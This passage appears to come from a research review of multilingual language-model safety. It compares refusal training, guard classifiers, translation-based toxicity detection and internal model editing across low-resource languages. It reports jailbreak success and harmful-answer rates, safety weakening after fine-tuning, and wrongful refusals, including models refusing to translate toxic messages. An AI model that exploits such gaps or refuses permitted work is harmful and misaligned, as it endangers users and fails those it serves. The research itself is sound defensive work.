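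Giving the teacher a ready-made refusal worked much worse than giving it the English request. Llama still failed on 11.6% of the requests, and its general knowledge score fell from 48.2% to 18.6%. The researchers suspect that the student learned a shortcut instead of the reasoning behind the refusal.

### Training a model to refuse under pressure

In *MULBERE*, Dunca, Sharma and colleagues (2025) change the model's activations while training it. For each language in turn, a program searches for small changes at four layers that would make a harmful answer more likely. The researchers train the model to refuse despite those changes, then train it on ordinary conversations so that it remains useful.

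Dunca and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2 in nine languages, three of which they had left out of the training. The best version cut the average rate of harmful answers from 4.1% to 1.0%. General knowledge scores hardly changed, but they did not test whether the model wrongly refused harmless requests.

The result is weak evidence about lower-resource languages. Llama 2's rate before the training was only 0.5% in Swahili and 0.4% in Amharic, and the program that graded the answers was inaccurate in both. Shen and colleagues found that most of Llama 2's answers in low-resource languages were irrelevant. Many of the "safe" answers here may therefore have been irrelevant too.

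The researchers also translated the ordinary conversations into each language, but the average rate then fell only to 2.0%. They blame the translations, some of which made no sense.

### When training weakens safety in another language

Safety training in some languages can make a model less safe in others. When Dunca and colleagues used only English to train Llama 2 to resist harmful requests, its rate of harmful answers rose from 4.5% to 6.1% in Spanish, from 5.5% to 6.9% in Mandarin, and even in English, from 4.7% to 7.0%.

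Qin and colleagues saw a larger effect when they trained Qwen3 in the usual way, on safe answers in four languages. The failure rate in Javanese, which was not one of the four, rose from 19.7% to 35.9%. But this kind of damage is avoidable, since Neuwinger and colleagues' training improved safety in new languages. They used 44 languages, and the wider range may have helped.

Lemofouet and colleagues describe work by Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025), who found that training a safe model on a new language can weaken its refusals even when every example is harmless. An open model adapted to a language such as Hausa may understand Hausa speakers better but refuse less often than the original, so its developers need to repeat the safety tests in every language the model supports.

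Learning from a stronger model carries a similar risk. Lemofouet and colleagues report that training open multilingual models on refusals copied from an OpenAI model raised jailbreak success by up to 16.6 points. Ambiguous refusals in the copied data caused the increase, and removing them reduced it.

### Guard models for local languages

Developers can train and replace a guard model without changing the main model, but it only addresses missed refusals. None of the guards below would detect a chatbot telling a patient to take tablets every four hours instead of every six.

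In *SEALGuard*, Shan and Yang (2025) trained a small set of added weights to turn a language model made for Southeast Asia into a guard that flags unsafe requests. The guard caught 97% of unsafe requests in a test covering English and nine Southeast Asian languages, and 99% of the requests it flagged were unsafe, so it rarely blocked harmless ones. Llama Guard, which its developers trained mainly on English, caught 59% in English and 50% in the other languages.

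Language explains only part of SEALGuard's advantage over Llama Guard, which missed two-fifths of the unsafe requests even in English. Google Translate produced the Southeast Asian versions of the requests, and SEALGuard was trained on the same collection it was tested on. A guard can do very well on text from one translation system and still perform poorly on what people in Laos or Myanmar actually write.

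In *CultureGuard*, Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025) try to adapt translated safety data to the target culture. One language model picks out English examples that depend on a particular culture, and another rewrites them for the target culture, still in English. Google Translate then translates all the examples into the target language. Finally, the researchers translate each example back into English and keep it only if its safety label hasn't changed.

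Adapting the data instead of only translating it brought a small gain. A guard trained on plain translations averaged 81.7 out of 100 over eight tests, and one trained on the adapted data averaged 82.8. Nearly half of that gain came from a single test. Most of the languages were well-resourced, such as German and Japanese.

Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't explicitly cover linguistic features, because they adapt the text before they translate it. The final filter may also remove the most useful examples. If the translator renders a local idiom for something harmful as harmless English, the example's label changes and the filter discards it.

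*A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) describes detectors that work unevenly across scripts and dialects and fail when people vary their spelling or mix scripts. For this reason, some newer detectors read bytes or characters instead of tokens. Detectors are also covering more languages, and *Omnilingual MT* (2026) introduces one for 1,600. A version trained only on English and Spanish ranked a toxic sentence above a harmless one about 82% of the time, averaged over the 30 languages in the test. This version does well above chance but is too unreliable to decide on its own which messages to block.

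### Should developers translate the examples or the message?

*LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard that Singapore's government uses, built for the local mixture of English, Chinese, Malay and Tamil. An OpenAI model turns each message into a list of numbers, and a very small classifier uses those numbers to label the message. Retraining the classifier takes about a minute on an ordinary processor. For comparison, the researchers also adapted a version of Llama Guard, which took 16 hours on a specialized chip and scored about the same on their own test.

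Training data mattered far more than model size. The classifier's average F1 score was 80.3 out of 100 when trained on real comments from Singaporean forums, compared with 45.3 when trained on public English datasets. Training on both raised the score only to 81.5.

Tan and colleagues then tried to improve the guard's performance on Tamil by having GPT-4o mini translate the Singlish comments. The table shows F1 scores on three sets of Tamil messages.

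| Training data | RabakBench | SGHateCheck | SGToxicGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singlish and some English (final version) | 66.5 | 64.5 | 71.5 |
| Singlish only | 50.9 | 45.6 | 30.0 |
| Singlish with translated Malay and Tamil | 23.1 | 36.5 | 23.1 |
| Translated Tamil only | 21.2 | 21.3 | 9.2 |

The guard performed better on Tamil when it was trained without translated Tamil. Tan and colleagues think the translations often lost the toxic meaning or got the context wrong.

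Yet translation can also help. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) tested methods for detecting toxic language in 17 languages. In 13 of 16 languages, translating a message into English and using an English classifier worked better than applying ready-made classifiers to the original.

Both results can be true because Tan's team translated the training examples, while the other researchers translated the messages to be checked. If a translator turns an insult into a mild remark in the training data, the remark probably keeps the label "unsafe", and the classifier learns to flag ordinary Tamil as unsafe. If a translator softens an incoming message in the same way, the guard misses only that message. Translations into English also tend to preserve more of the meaning than translations into Tamil.

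The two studies also differed in what they compared translation with. The 13 wins were against classifiers trained on other kinds of text. Against classifiers trained on the same kind of text as the test, translation won in only three of seven languages. Training on real local examples therefore seems to be the best choice where they exist, and translating the message is a reasonable substitute where they don't.

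In *Translate, then Detect*, translation helped more in languages with more text and better translation systems, where people need it less. The clearest result for lower-resource languages was that, in six of seven, a small English classifier judged translated text more accurately than a Llama model did. Lemofouet and colleagues' review is more favorable to translation and presents it as the better method for most low-resource languages.

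Translation adds two weaknesses. A safety-trained model may refuse to translate a toxic message, which leaves the guard with nothing to check. Extra training in translation reduced these refusals in every language, but improved detection mostly in the better-resourced ones. A literal translation of a slur or code word may also look harmless in English.

### Changing the model's internals

Developers can also edit a model directly. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (Banerjee, 2025) presents one method for this, Soteria, as part of a doctoral thesis. Soteria adjusts attention heads, the components that determine how much each earlier token influences the current one. It finds the heads that contribute most to harmful answers in a given language and adjusts only those, which changes a small fraction of the model.

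Banerjee reports fewer unsafe answers in high-, medium- and low-resource languages. Lemofouet and colleagues add that the models maintained their writing quality, but their summary gives no figure for wrongful refusals. Soteria avoids full retraining, but it requires access to the model's weights and identifying the attention heads for each language.

Another method in their review might help with both kinds of failure. Shin and Hwang (2026) transplant the layers that carry safety features from a well-aligned model into one that is better at a low-resource language. The resulting model should keep most of its comprehension of that language and gain the aligned model's refusals. The method made models safer on Deng and colleagues' requests without lowering the models' general scores.

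Safety gains from editing a model's internals don't always carry over to new tests. Adding the refusal direction made models much safer in several studies, but when Qin and colleagues tried a method based on it, Llama failed on 22.4% of the requests, slightly more than the 21.2% without the method. They were comparing it with their own method, so they may not have found its best settings.

### Asking what the speaker meant

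An interpreter who hears an unfamiliar expression can ask the speaker to explain it. A chatbot could do the same with the Persian idiom about burning the back of one's hand by asking, "Have you burned yourself, or do you mean that you won't do this again?" The question takes the patient a few seconds to answer, and it works whichever reading the model would have chosen. Asking could also prevent a wrongful refusal when someone describes their mood with a violent phrase.

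A model may not detect that it could be wrong. GPT-OSS-20B mistook a Hausa rat poison for an insect without expressing any doubt, and the medical models in Ghosh and colleagues' test expressed uncertainty least often in the lower-resource languages. Developers could instead have the chatbot check its reading whenever a mistake would change the advice, even if the model seems sure.

Clarification can also make a harmful request easier to answer. In Marx and Dunaiski's study, models gave more harmful answers when native speakers responded to their replies than when conversations were replayed. If a model has been deflecting requests because it didn't understand them, an explanation from the user may be enough to make it comply. Developers who add clarifying questions should therefore strengthen refusals in the same language.

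### Having the listener repeat it back

Clinicians often ask patients to explain in their own words what they are going to do. If the mother who heard that amoxicillin went "in the ears" had been asked how she would give the first dose, her answer would have revealed the interpreter's error.

To check understanding, a chatbot can restate the patient's problem before it gives advice, and the patient can restate the advice afterwards. Suppose a man writes in Turkish that his daughter didn't use her inhaler, and the chatbot misses the negative. A reply that begins "So she has used her inhaler and is still short of breath" gives him a chance to correct the mistake.

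Two earlier results suggest when this would work. In the Toronto test of Google Translate, a transcript of the speaker's words exposed misheard words but not bad translations. A restatement in different words reveals more of how the model interpreted the speaker. In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, rewriting a patient's account as a clinical summary made the models more accurate. A chatbot that already writes such a summary could show it to the patient before using it.

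Neither result comes from a trial of repeating back, and the method is limited with idioms. If a model restates *dusukasi* as "your heart is crying", the patient will agree, because those are the words she used. The restatement has to include the model's conclusion, such as "You are sad about something that happened, but you are sleeping and eating normally." This check does not prevent missed refusals, and there is no reason to expect it to increase wrongful refusals.

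### Trained people and native speakers

Some exchanges are too risky to leave to unsupervised software. Tan and colleagues recommend human oversight of LionGuard 2 in high-stakes settings. Hospitals have good reason to prefer well-trained interpreters, who make fewer consequential errors. A trained person can help with misunderstanding and missed refusals, but costs more than software and may not be available at night or in a rare language.

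A hospital also has to decide when to call an interpreter. If it relies on the model to recognize emergencies, it will miss patients who describe theirs in idioms the model doesn't understand. It would be safer to decide in advance which situations call for an interpreter, such as consent to surgery, a change of medicine, or any conversation that staff have identified as being about self-harm.

Native speakers are just as useful before a system is deployed. Tan and colleagues had them write 391 test messages, on which LionGuard 2 outperformed its rivals in Chinese and Malay but did only moderately well in Tamil. Neuwinger and colleagues asked safety experts, all native or fluent speakers, to check a sample of their data in 11 languages. The experts agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones, although model judges had approved them all. Some of the refusals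 counted as wrongful in the MSafeTemp results may therefore have been reasonable.

Most of the remedies in this section have been tested mainly on translations of English requests, which contain few of the idioms and local references that people use. MSafeTemp kept the wording of each request fixed and changed only the terms in the blanks. Local and generic terms produced harmful answers about equally often, but fewer than half of the requests that drew a harmful answer did so with both kinds of term. A test that uses only generic terms would therefore miss the requests that succeed only with local ones.
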